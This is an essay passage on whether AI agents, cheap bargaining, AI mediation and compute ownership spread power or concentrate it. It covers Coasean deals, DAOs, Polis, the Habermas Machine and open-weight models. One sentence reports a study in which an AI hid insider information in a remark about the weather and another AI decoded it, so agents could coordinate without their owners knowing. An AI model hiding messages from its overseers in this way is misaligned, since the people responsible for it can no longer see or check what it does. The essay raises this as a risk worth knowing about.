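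Coase saw firms and governments as ways of avoiding the cost of bargaining. A manager gives an order where independent traders would have to negotiate, and a government can tell everyone what to do. He was sceptical of regulation in general, but thought it could well be the better choice for problems such as smoke, which affect too many people for private deals. If AI makes it easy for large numbers of people to strike deals, this reason for central control weakens. However, AI also makes it easier to give orders and check that people obey them, so control could still become more centralised.

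### Agents that negotiate for people

Seb Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) describes what bargaining might look like if AI made it easy. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an AI advocate that knows their preferences in detail and negotiates with millions of others. If your child has asthma, your agent could charge diesel lorries a lot to use your street. A lorry's agent would either pay you and your neighbours or choose another route. If a neighbour in labour needed to reach the hospital, all the agents could drop their prices at once to clear the road.

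Agents could also help people who are too scattered to organise. Krier suggests that 10,000 residents near a factory could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price for accepting more pollution. He would settle some matters, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by equal votes rather than money. His proposal would leave fewer decisions to the state, but would keep it as a "framework guarantor" that defines rights, runs the courts and prevents violence.

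The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) are more cautious. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, they expect AI agents to make searching, negotiating and writing contracts much cheaper. An agent can pursue many negotiations at once and keep them going for months, because it costs so little to run. It could also ask an employer about maternity leave without revealing which applicant wanted to know.

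Agents might also make it practical to match people in better ways. In the deferred acceptance method, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, workers apply to their favourite employer first. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. This repeats until every worker has a place or has run out of employers to try. At the end, no worker and employer would both rather have each other than what they got. The method needs long rankings that few people have the patience to write, but Shahidi and colleagues think an agent could work them out from conversation and past choices. A central computer might run the matching, but it would follow the participants' own preferences.

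Making communication easier can also make things worse. If agents can send out hundreds of tailored job applications, employers have more to read and find it harder to tell who really wants the job. One of Krier's readers similarly objected that some effort is useful because it shows that a person is serious. Sellers may also make their prices more confusing to defeat the agents. Price differences between shops largely survived the internet, though many economists had expected it to eliminate them. Shahidi and colleagues therefore leave the overall effect on welfare open. They explicitly set superintelligence aside, so their analysis is about markets with capable but limited agents.

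### Why cheap bargaining can still fail

Suppose the households in the valley try to replace their warden with a contract. Each household that signs agrees to pay a fine of 8 coins if it shirks, and the contract takes effect only if all ten sign. The fine would deter shirking as the warden's did, but each household would gain 20 coins instead of 15 because there would be no warden to pay.

But one household could refuse to sign until each of the others paid it 15 coins. The others would still each be 5 coins better off than with no ditch, and the household that held out would end up with 155. The households could prevent this by letting the contract take effect once nine have signed. But then each would rather be the one that doesn't sign, because if nine households work, each of them gains 17 coins after the cost of its labour, while the one that stays at home gets 27. Faster negotiation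 doesn't stop people from holding out when a contract needs everyone, or from free riding when it doesn't.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about companies that replace workers with AI. Each company saves on wages, but its former workers have less to spend at the other companies. Even if negotiating were free, each company would still gain by automating while the others held back.

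People can sometimes overcome these problems. As Krier notes, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that successfully manage shared fisheries and forests under their own rules. Their members usually deal with each other for years and can see who is cheating. AI agents could make it easier to watch for cheating in larger groups, though this would also mean more surveillance.

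Private information is another obstacle. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining rules can guarantee every worthwhile trade if the buyer and seller each know only their own valuation, either might value the object more, both can refuse to trade, and no outsider subsidises the deal. Each side has a reason to misstate its valuation, and any rules that remove that reason either prevent some worthwhile trades or require a subsidy.

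Suppose the buyer's and seller's valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100. Trade would benefit both sides in half of all cases. But under the best possible rules, they trade only if the object is worth at least $25 more to the buyer than to the seller, which happens in 28% of cases. About 16% of the possible gain is lost. The problem can be much worse in a large group. In 1990, George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed that if everyone has a veto over a shared project, the chance of agreement can fall towards zero as the group grows, even when the project is almost certainly worth its cost.

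Krier tries to solve this with a bargaining club. Suppose a developer wants to put up an ugly building. Each homeowner privately tells the software the lowest payment they would accept, and the software makes the developer a single offer at a common price. Krier argues that homeowners wouldn't gain by exaggerating, because it could prevent the deal and wouldn't increase their own payment. But if every homeowner has to consent, the common price has to satisfy whoever asks for the most, and that person can raise it by exaggerating. Fixing the price in advance would remove this incentive, but a badly chosen price could prevent a deal that would have benefited everyone.

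He also suggests taxing people on the price they claim. At 2% a year, someone who said a house was worth $10 million would pay $200,000. This would discourage bluffing, but it would be hard on an elderly owner who honestly didn't want to leave at any price.

Keeping private how much they value things sometimes prevents people from making good deals, but it also protects them from others who would charge them the most they would pay. A superintelligence might predict these valuations so well that people could no longer keep them private. More deals would then go through, but whoever had the predictions could take most of the gain. For example, a builder who knew that quiet was worth exactly $4 to each household could charge each one $3.89 for it, leaving each household a cent better off after the cost of bargaining.

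### Who starts with the rights, and who has the better agent?

A person can make money by threatening to do something the law allows. A builder with no intention of working at night could announce that he would, so that the households would pay him not to. Coase acknowledged that a rancher might enlarge his herd for a similar reason, but he treated such moves as preliminary and thought they wouldn't affect the final allocation of resources. They do affect who gets the money. If AI makes it easy to threaten millions of people, the law will have to distinguish between activities people want to do and those they propose only to be paid not to do them.

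Krier accepts that bargaining can't settle the initial rights, and calls their allocation a constitutional choice. He would start from existing law and let democratic politics change it. Rights also matter for AI systems that learn by trial and error. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) summarises research in which, without property rights, two learning agents could fail to reach the best joint outcome because neither accounted for the harm it did to the other. Suitable payments between them solved the problem.

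Even with equal rights, the rich can pay more and the poor may need to sell. Suppose 50 poor households would each accept $1 to let a polluting lorry pass, while 50 rich households on another street would each want $20. The lorry's owner pays $50 instead of $1,000 by always sending it down the poor street. The poor households agreed to this and have a little more money, but their children breathe the fumes. Forming a coalition helps them bargain, but it doesn't remove the need for money that made them ask for so little.

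A voluntary deal can also become difficult to refuse. Krier imagines a health insurer that offers a discount to customers who share their eating habits and let their agents discourage sugary food. Suppose the insurer has equal numbers of customers who cost it $100, $200 and $300 a month, and charges everyone $200. The third who cost least share their data and pay $100. The premium for the rest rises to $250, so the middle third share their data too, and the last third pay $300. Everyone is free to refuse, but only people who can afford the higher premium keep any privacy.

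The quality of people's agents could also matter. In the night-work example, the builder would accept anything above $150 and the households could pay up to $195 after the cost of bargaining, so a more skilful agent could win much of the $45 between those figures for its owner. Krier expects agents to become cheap and similar, just as a billionaire's phone today is no better than anyone else's. He would also give people vouchers or computing credits to pay for them. Shahidi and colleagues agree that software is cheap to copy, but warn that if more computing power makes agents bargain better, the price of an agent could rise with the stakes.

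Early experiments suggest that the choice of agent matters. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had language models haggle in simulated consumer markets. Bargaining ability differed between models and tended to increase with size, and the seller's model affected the result more than the buyer's did. An agent's instructions may matter too. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which studies bargaining between firms in a supply chain, cautions that the way its agents divided the gains doesn't simply reflect the models' own tendencies, because each agent had instructions written for its role. Agents may also struggle when the parties' positions are asymmetric, as models did in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), where they negotiated and carried out their own contracts.

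*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) warns that people with weak agents could lose to people with strong ones, but argues that agents could also free users from the power online platforms now have over them. Whether they do depends partly on who controls the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish a "bring-your-own" agent, which works for the user on many sites, from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends to its customers. The platform's agent may work more smoothly on its own site, but it can steer people towards whatever earns the platform most.

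### Contracts that enforce themselves

Some technologists also hope to do without much of the state's role in enforcement. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*, argues that civilisation is already a kind of superintelligence, because it combines the knowledge of countless people and institutions that cooperate voluntarily. It recommends bringing many AI systems into this arrangement, where they would hold each other in check, instead of building one AI to run the world. An agent that is small compared with all the others has reason to support rules that let it trade with them. This reason disappears if one agent or its owner grows strong enough to take what it wants, so the argument depends on power already being widely spread.

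Cryptography could help people cooperate without having to trust each other. In the main example in the Foresight Institute's chapter, Alice encrypts an AI model and sends it to Bob, who trains it on his private data. She can decrypt the improved model without seeing his data, and he can't copy her model. The chapter concedes that this is too expensive to do on a large scale for now. It also describes a study in which an AI concealed insider information about Microsoft in a remark about the weather, which a second AI understood. Agents could therefore make arrangements their owners knew nothing about, whether their messages were encrypted or public.

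Cryptography might help more with the joint refusal that the valley's households found difficult. Each household could submit a sealed pledge to stop paying the warden, and the software would reveal the pledges only once eight had arrived. A household that pledged early would risk nothing if too few others joined. In a city, though, the authorities could submit seven false pledges and wait for the first real one, so the software would need a way to tell real people from invented ones.

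A smart contract is a program that carries out an agreement automatically. It usually runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain with none of them in charge. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) studies decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which people run through smart contracts. One of them, ConstitutionDAO, raised more than $40 million from thousands of people in days to bid for a rare copy of the US Constitution. It lost the auction, and the contract refunded the money.

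Most DAOs are much less democratic than their name suggests. Members usually get one vote per token, and they can buy more tokens. Balietti and colleagues cite an analysis of 342 DAOs in which voters who each had more than 5% of the votes cast on a proposal controlled 76.2% of the voting power. Participation averaged about 6.3%, compared with 70% to 80% in ordinary corporations. In 2024, a large investor in the lending service Compound bought enough tokens to pass a proposal that directed 30% of its reserves to a vault the investor controlled. The investor followed the voting rules, though most people would probably call this theft.

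AI agents that voted for their owners could raise participation, but under one token, one vote, people with more tokens would still have more votes. Smart contracts also have little control over the physical world. A contract could hold the households' $175 overnight and pay the builder at dawn if a sensor had recorded no noise. But the households would still have to trust whoever installed the sensor, and the contract couldn't stop the builder from drilling.

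### Plurality

The economist Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, wrote *Plurality* (2024) with a large group of collaborators. The book argues for technology that helps people work together across their differences without erasing them. Weyl and Tang don't think private contracts are enough. They oppose both government by AI experts and a society made up only of individuals trading with each other, because people also belong to families, towns, religions and other groups that share things.

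One of the main examples is Polis, an online tool that Taiwan used in 2015 to discuss how to regulate Uber. People posted short statements and voted on each other's, but couldn't reply directly, which gave them fewer opportunities to quarrel. *Toward building deliberative digital media* describes how Polis uses machine learning to show people where they agree and how opinions are grouped. In Taiwan, supporters and opponents of Uber agreed on several points, such as proper insurance for passengers. These points influenced the later rules, though the government wasn't obliged to accept the results.

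Weyl and Tang also favour quadratic voting, which lets people show how strongly they feel. Everyone receives the same number of credits, so rich people have no automatic advantage. Casting n votes on one question uses n² credits. With 100 credits, you could cast 10 votes on one question or 5 votes on each of four. A small group that cares deeply can therefore outvote a larger group that hardly cares, but only by giving up influence on other questions. However, someone who could spread 100 credits over 100 false accounts would have 100 votes on one question instead of 10. The method works only if somebody can make sure that each account belongs to a different person.

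### An AI that drafts agreements

Polis shows where people agree, but they still have to turn that agreement into a common position. Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator to do this, called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it in Britain on divisive issues such as Brexit, immigration, the minimum wage and climate change (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

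In a typical session, about five people each wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and showed the group the highest-ranked statements. The participants ranked these themselves and criticised the winner. The system then wrote revised versions, and the group voted again. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

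Altogether, 5,734 people took part. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, a modest advantage over the 50% expected if they had no preference. The human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals, so we can't conclude from the experiment that the machine is better than an experienced mediator. The machine was much faster, though, taking seconds rather than several minutes.

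The groups were also less divided afterwards, which didn't happen when people read each other's opinions without a mediator. The results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly chosen to reflect the British population. But a group can become less divided because its members have learned something or because a well-written compromise makes them forget a good objection, and it's impossible to tell which from the fall in disagreement alone.

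It matters a great deal who sets the mediator's rules, because different rules can select different statements. Suppose three people would rate statement A 9 out of 10 and statement B 6, while two others would rate A 1 and B 5. A wins a majority vote and has the higher total, 29 to 28. B wins if the system tries to please the least satisfied person. None of these rules is obviously the only fair one. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, see it as an advantage that designers have to choose the rule openly and can adjust it, for example to give minorities more weight.

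The machine's first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, but after the critiques it gave minorities too much weight. The formal vote covers only the statements that the first model writes, so whoever trains that model could keep some compromises out of the vote.

Other researchers question the aim of reaching consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that Habermas never thought discussion should be steered towards consensus, and that steering it may conflict with people's freedom to reason for themselves. Oleart and Palomo Hernández worry that treating politics as a technical problem hides real conflicts of interest. For instance, if an employer and a trade union disagree about wages, a statement both accept may be too vague to change anybody's pay. The machine also doesn't give participants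 any facts, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that it only looks for common ground among people who are already informed.

Later work has tried to include more people. Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that public consultation helped to produce a fairer system for allocating donated kidneys in the United States, but took 20 years. They ask whether AI could ease the conflict between wide participation, equal influence and careful discussion. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that the remaining limit is human attention, since people still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops. It goes further than the original machine by letting AI representatives deliberate for people. This would save people effort, but they might miss the experience of changing their minds, and could end up committed to a position they had never considered.

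Experiments with small groups can't show how AI mediation would work for a state. The participants weren't dividing up a budget, and nobody had to obey the final statement. They had little reason to lie about their opinions, whereas a company or political party with billions of dollars at stake could submit thousands of false ones. Strangers who agree on a paragraph about immigration may still refuse to pay for what it recommends. The experiments do show that an AI mediator can help ordinary people find wording they all accept. That is useful in a town meeting and perhaps in a parliament, though the mediator can't replace either institution.

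### Who would run the common system?

Agents can bargain on a large scale only if they use a common format for offers, can identify each other, and have some remedy when one of them breaks an agreement. Forethought expects AI to make coordination much easier. A reader replied that the real breakthrough would be an intermediary that everyone trusts to be neutral. But if people relied on the same intermediary for most of their agreements, it would have a great deal of power over them.

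Verifying identity is particularly difficult because AI can easily imitate people. According to Shahidi and colleagues, platforms could require everyone to log in, though someone who is banned can open another account. A stricter method is to prove that each account belongs to a different human. The World Foundation does this by scanning people's irises, and says the system can protect their privacy. Yet if most agents refused to deal with anyone who lacked such proof, whoever issued the proof could shut a person out of much of the economy by withholding it.

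Krier's proposal still needs a state, because he relies on courts to make a haulage company pay the fees its agent agreed to. He acknowledges Acemoglu's point that rulers can't credibly promise not to misuse their power later, because nobody can enforce the promise against them. He proposes publishing agreements and automating audits to make theft and bribery harder to hide. This helps if voters or judges can act on what the audits reveal, but a ruler who no longer needs anyone's cooperation could ignore the audits.

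The internet's history gives some reason for concern. Early users could publish without asking permission, but as Balietti and colleagues note, a few large companies now set the terms for much of what people do there. Even many DAOs hold their votes on a central website because voting on a blockchain is expensive. A related question is whether the companies that own the AI models would also control the agents.

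A common standard doesn't always need an owner. People can change their email provider and still write to everyone they know, because the providers all use the same public standards. An identity register is harder to leave, since a new register is of little use until other people's agents accept it. A register must also exclude fake identities, and nobody has yet shown how to run one that does this for billions of people without giving someone the power to exclude real people.

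## Is AI capability spreading to individuals or gathering in a few hands?

People can now use far more capable AI than they could a few years ago, for much less money. Yet a few companies own most of the hardware that AI runs on, and their share is growing. Both trends can continue, because a company can let everyone use a technology without giving up ownership of it.

### A superintelligence for everyone

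In *Personal Superintelligence*, a July 2025 letter, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg imagines everyone having an AI that knows them deeply and helps them pursue their own goals. By contrast, he says, others in the industry want to use superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work, while humanity lives on "a dole of its output". Zuckerberg argues that progress has always come from individuals following their own aspirations, and that technology has gradually freed people to do this. He notes that 200 years ago, 90% of people were farmers growing food to survive.

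His plan would let people do more, but it would also give Meta power over them. He expects people to use the AI mainly through devices such as glasses, which would see and hear what their wearers do all day. Meta would build the infrastructure behind these devices, and it earns nearly all its money from advertising. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites estimates that in mid-2025 about half of Meta's AI compute ran the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Meta's assistant would therefore have the same conflict of interest as the agents that other platforms lend their customers.

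One-person firms are a more concrete hope. In 2024, Sam Altman said that he and some other technology executives had a bet on when the first one-person billion-dollar company would appear. The Israeli programmer Maor Shlomo got part of the way there with Base44, a service that writes software from a description in ordinary language. He sold it to the web company Wix for $80 million in June 2025, about six months after starting it without outside investors. By then he had eight employees and was paying other companies for the language models the service used. The number of one-person firms is poor evidence of AI's effect, since about four in five American businesses had no employees even before ChatGPT. Their owners' earnings, and the share they pay to AI suppliers, would be better evidence.

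On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a post that superintelligence was close. He rejected a "handover" of society to AI and called for technology that gives all humans "greater agency and empowerment", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He thinks this is possible, but probably only if the whole industry leaves its current "default path". ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near* (2026) reports that he added the next day that Zuckerberg had called on all AI developers to use the vast majority of their compute to serve people and customers rather than to let AI improve itself.

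The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* points out that Wang didn't say whether Meta itself is on the default path. Common Dreams quotes the statistician Will Fithian, who complained that Wang named no alternative and didn't suggest that Meta would slow down or that the government should intervene. Zuckerberg's proposal about compute is at least specific enough to check. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, so the proposal would mean a large change for at least one leading developer. But serving customers doesn't always empower the public, because customers include employers who use AI to replace staff.

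### Back to the mainframe?

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, argues that AI capability is gathering in a few hands in *All Watched Over*, a July 2026 post on the blog Windows on Theory. He compares today's AI with the mainframe computers of the 1960s, which were large, expensive machines from companies such as IBM. Many people on the left hated them as part of the military-industrial complex. A group of Californian enthusiasts thought small, cheap computers could free people instead, and their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer.

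Barak sees AI moving the other way. According to scaling laws, developers can make AI more intelligent by using more compute, data and power, so they build bigger systems in ever larger data centres. If only a few parties can afford these, they may capture all the economic value. Amodei has described advanced AI as a "country of geniuses in a data center", and Barak asks whether the company that owns the data centre or the AI itself would rule that country.

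He worries that power could concentrate by default, but doesn't think scaling laws determine the outcome, since people and legislators can still choose how much efficiency to give up for individual autonomy. He wants developers to spread power from the start, because a centralised approach may never lead to a decentralised future.

The mainframe comparison can also support a more hopeful conclusion. Personal computers never matched the largest machines of their time, but they changed people's lives because they became good enough for writing letters or keeping a small firm's accounts. AI of a given capability is also becoming smaller and cheaper, even as the most capable systems get larger. So Barak's argument is strongest where people compete with the owners of the largest systems, and weaker where they only need a tool that is good enough for their task.

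### What people can get, and what it costs

Epoch AI estimates that around one billion people use OpenAI's products. Very few technologies have reached so many people so quickly. The figure doesn't distinguish someone who occasionally asks for a recipe from someone who runs a business with AI, and having a billion people use one company's products is itself a kind of concentration.

The price of a fixed level of AI capability has fallen sharply. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that in November 2022, the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on a broad test of knowledge cost $20 per million tokens (words or pieces of words). By October 2024, the price was $0.07, nearly 300 times less. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of a given level of performance was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Prices have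 kept falling, and Zvi's *AI #189* lists Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output.

These figures don't mean that the best AI is getting cheaper. Difficult tasks can use millions of tokens, and developers keep some dangerous capabilities from the public. According to Epoch AI, the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. If this continues, the customers who can pay the most may get most of the strongest AI, while everyone else gets excellent but older models.

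Anyone with enough hardware can download and run open-weight models, so how far they lag behind closed models is another measure of how far capability has spread. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and 7 points.

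Hacking tests point to a different trend. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that leading open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. A newer open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, then beat the earlier GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber exploits*, remained far behind the leading American models. So it isn't clear whether the gap is closing.

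Open models may also lag further behind than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't have used in training. The public tests appear to understate the lag by almost a factor of two. However, people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting can make those models look worse than they are.

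By the earlier formula for leads, a four-month lag would make the best closed model 1.26 times as capable as the best open one if capability doubled every year, but 16 times as capable if it doubled every month. The closed developers' best models are still similar in capability. Zvi writes in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index in November 2026.

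### Who owns the machines?

Ownership of compute is much more concentrated than use of AI. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes about a quarter of the total to Google alone and just over 5% to all Chinese companies combined. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and any computing power those companies rent abroad. To compare different chips, Epoch AI converts them into equivalent numbers of Nvidia H100s using their maximum speed on one type of calculation, which may differ from their speed in practice.

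The supply chain behind these data centres is even more concentrated. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) attributes more than 60% of the total computing power of AI chips to Nvidia, which designs its chips but doesn't make them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components assumes that the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips, with a range of 85% to 95%. Epoch AI took this figure from industry analysts rather than measuring it. TSMC also does virtually all the specialised packaging that joins a high-end AI chip to its memory. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* names just three producers of that memory.

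| Stage | Main companies | Estimated share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owning AI compute | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | 71% |
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia | over 60% |
| Making the most advanced chips | TSMC | about 90% |
| Packaging high-end AI chips | TSMC | nearly all |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | nearly all |

Epoch AI estimates that Meta owns about 10% of the world's AI compute, which leaves about 61% for Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle together. This is hard to reconcile with a widely quoted figure in Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, which says that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone control more than two-thirds. That figure may refer to cloud computing in general. The paper also puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% in early 2026. This can be consistent with the lower Nvidia figure above,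 because it measures the value of chips sold in one quarter, and Nvidia's chips are expensive.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the best-known models, rent almost all of their compute. Epoch AI's central estimates for December 2025 are that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's superintelligence laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together they used about 6.1 million, or 38% of the roughly 16 million probably in operation. The rest had many other uses, including running smaller developers' models, open-weight models and video recommendation software.

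This division gives some protection against control by one company, because cloud providers and AI developers depend on each other. But the developers' share may grow. In an illustrative example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year, while the world total triples. Their share would reach about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. This growth would require enormous investment, and developers' compute can't grow faster than the world's supply indefinitely.

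### Who gains from the same tool?

Experiments show that AI can help one person do work that used to take two. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, studied 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, who spent a day developing ideas for real products. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one specialist in research and development and one in commercial work.

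Expert judges then rated the proposals. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. Pairs with AI were also the most likely to produce a proposal in the top 10%. Without AI, technical staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but both groups proposed a more balanced mix when they used it.

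This is good evidence that AI can give individuals expertise they lack. It doesn't show that they gain independence, because the participants were employees using a tool their company provided, and the company could respond by halving its teams. The judges also rated proposals rather than products already on the market. The AI was based on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are more than two years old.

Kenyan entrepreneurs had more mixed results. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Nicholas Otis and colleagues studied 640 small-business owners, giving some a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no clear difference to sales and profits. But owners whose businesses had been doing well before the experiment improved by about 15%, while those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse. Equal access to the same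 AI can therefore widen the gap between businesses.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found the opposite among 5,172 customer-support workers. An AI assistant increased the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15%, with the largest gains among the less skilled and almost none among the best. The assistant had learned from conversations that included those of the best workers, and it suggested what to say in a fairly routine job, whereas the Kenyan owners had to decide for themselves which advice suited their business. AI may therefore help weaker performers most when someone else has already defined the task, and stronger performers most when users must judge which advice is good. That judgement matters a great deal for anyone trying to work without a boss.

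Newer trials show how quickly such results can go out of date. The research organisation METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. With tools from early 2025, they took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although they believed it had made them faster. When METR repeated the experiment with later tools, programmers from the original group took about 18% less time with AI. The margin of error included no effect, but METR thought the real benefit was probably bigger, because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

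In 2026, Rembrand Koning, who had also worked on the Kenyan study, and colleagues reported on an experiment with 515 start-ups. They showed some founders how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. These founders' firms then found 44% more uses for it and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others, with the gains concentrated among the most successful. Knowing how to use AI therefore mattered, even though all the founders could buy it. None of these trials used the models of late 2026, and a superintelligence that needed hardly any guidance might make users' skill much less important.

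### How both trends can continue

The world's AI compute is growing so fast that people can have much more of it while their share shrinks. If the total grows by 3.3 times a year, as it has since 2022, it became about eight times as large between early 2024 and the end of 2025. The five largest owners' share rose from 63% to 71%, so their compute grew about ninefold. Everyone else's share fell from 37% to 29%, but their compute still grew more than sixfold. ("Everyone else" here is mostly other companies and governments, not individuals.)

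Whether the others are better or worse off depends on what they want to do. A patient who asks an AI to explain a diagnosis loses nothing if a company has a better AI, but a tenant in a legal dispute with a large landlord might be worse off if the landlord has a better one. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If the tenant can put in 1 unit and the landlord puts in 9, the tenant has a 10% chance. If AI then makes the tenant's effort 10 times as effective and the landlord's 50 times, their efforts are worth 10 and 450 units, and the tenant's chance falls to about 2%. The tenant can do ten times as much as before, but the landlord has more power over the tenant. If the multipliers were swapped, the tenant's chance would rise to about 36%.

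Real disputes don't follow this formula exactly, since a tenant with an overwhelming case should win anyway. AI might well help weaker parties most at first, because many tenants have no lawyer, and a landlord with ten lawyers gains less from another. This advantage could disappear once each side's strength depends mainly on how much compute it can buy.

Owners can also profit from spreading AI widely. Stead and Hobbs describe a developer that offers its systems to everyone but keeps almost all the economic benefit. Suppose AI brings a shop an extra $1,000 a month. If only one company supplies the AI and knows what it is worth to the shop, that company can charge $999. Every shop then has powerful AI but is barely richer, and the supplier can use its profits to buy more compute or political influence.

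### What open weights change

An open-weight model can limit the power of a company that supplies a better model, even if most shops never use the open one. Suppose the newest model would bring a shop $1,000 a month, while an older open model would bring it $900 and cost $20 to run, for a gain of $880. The shop will pay for the newest model only if it gains at least as much, so the supplier can charge no more than $120 a month. A weaker open model would limit the price less. If it brought in only $300, the supplier could charge $720.

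Open weights also make users harder to cut off, because no developer can close their accounts or change a model they have already downloaded. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that people can modify these models to suit their needs. Users, including criminals, can also remove the safeguards. A government would find it much harder to censor millions of private copies than a few large companies.

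Running the best open models takes far more hardware than most people have. The investor Tunguz puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so it would take at least 18 of them to hold the model. At $25,000 each, the chips alone would cost $450,000. Much smaller open models run on a good laptop, but they are less capable.

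Sharing the hardware is also much cheaper than owning it. The chips must read many parameters from memory to produce each token, but one reading can serve many users at once. If 18 rented chips cost $45 an hour, one person using them alone pays all of it, while 500 people sharing them at the same time pay 9 cents each. So even a free model is cheaper to run in a large data centre. Many people who use open-weight models will rent capacity there, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the biggest cloud companies host open-weight models as well as closed ones.

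Those users are still better off than customers of a closed model, because they can take the same model to another provider. Many providers can compete to host it, although they all depend on the same few chipmakers. If the large clouds all refused a customer, or a government ordered them to, the customer would need its own hardware or a smaller provider.

Developers also decide whether to release the next open model. In his letter, Zuckerberg promises to share the benefits of superintelligence as broadly as possible, but he also says Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, read this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to release less. If the leading open developers stopped publishing their models, people could keep the copies they had. But the four-month gap would grow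 by a month every month unless someone else had the money and chips to train a replacement.

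## Does preventing catastrophe require central control?

Tools that help people design medicines or repair software can also help them make poisons or break into hospitals' computers. If AI gives everyone such tools, that includes the few who want to kill huge numbers of people. Everybody else may then want a government strong enough to stop them, so empowering individuals could create a demand for central control. How much control this would take depends mainly on whether defence can keep up with attack, which nobody knows yet.

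### One attacker in a million

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in some ways). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

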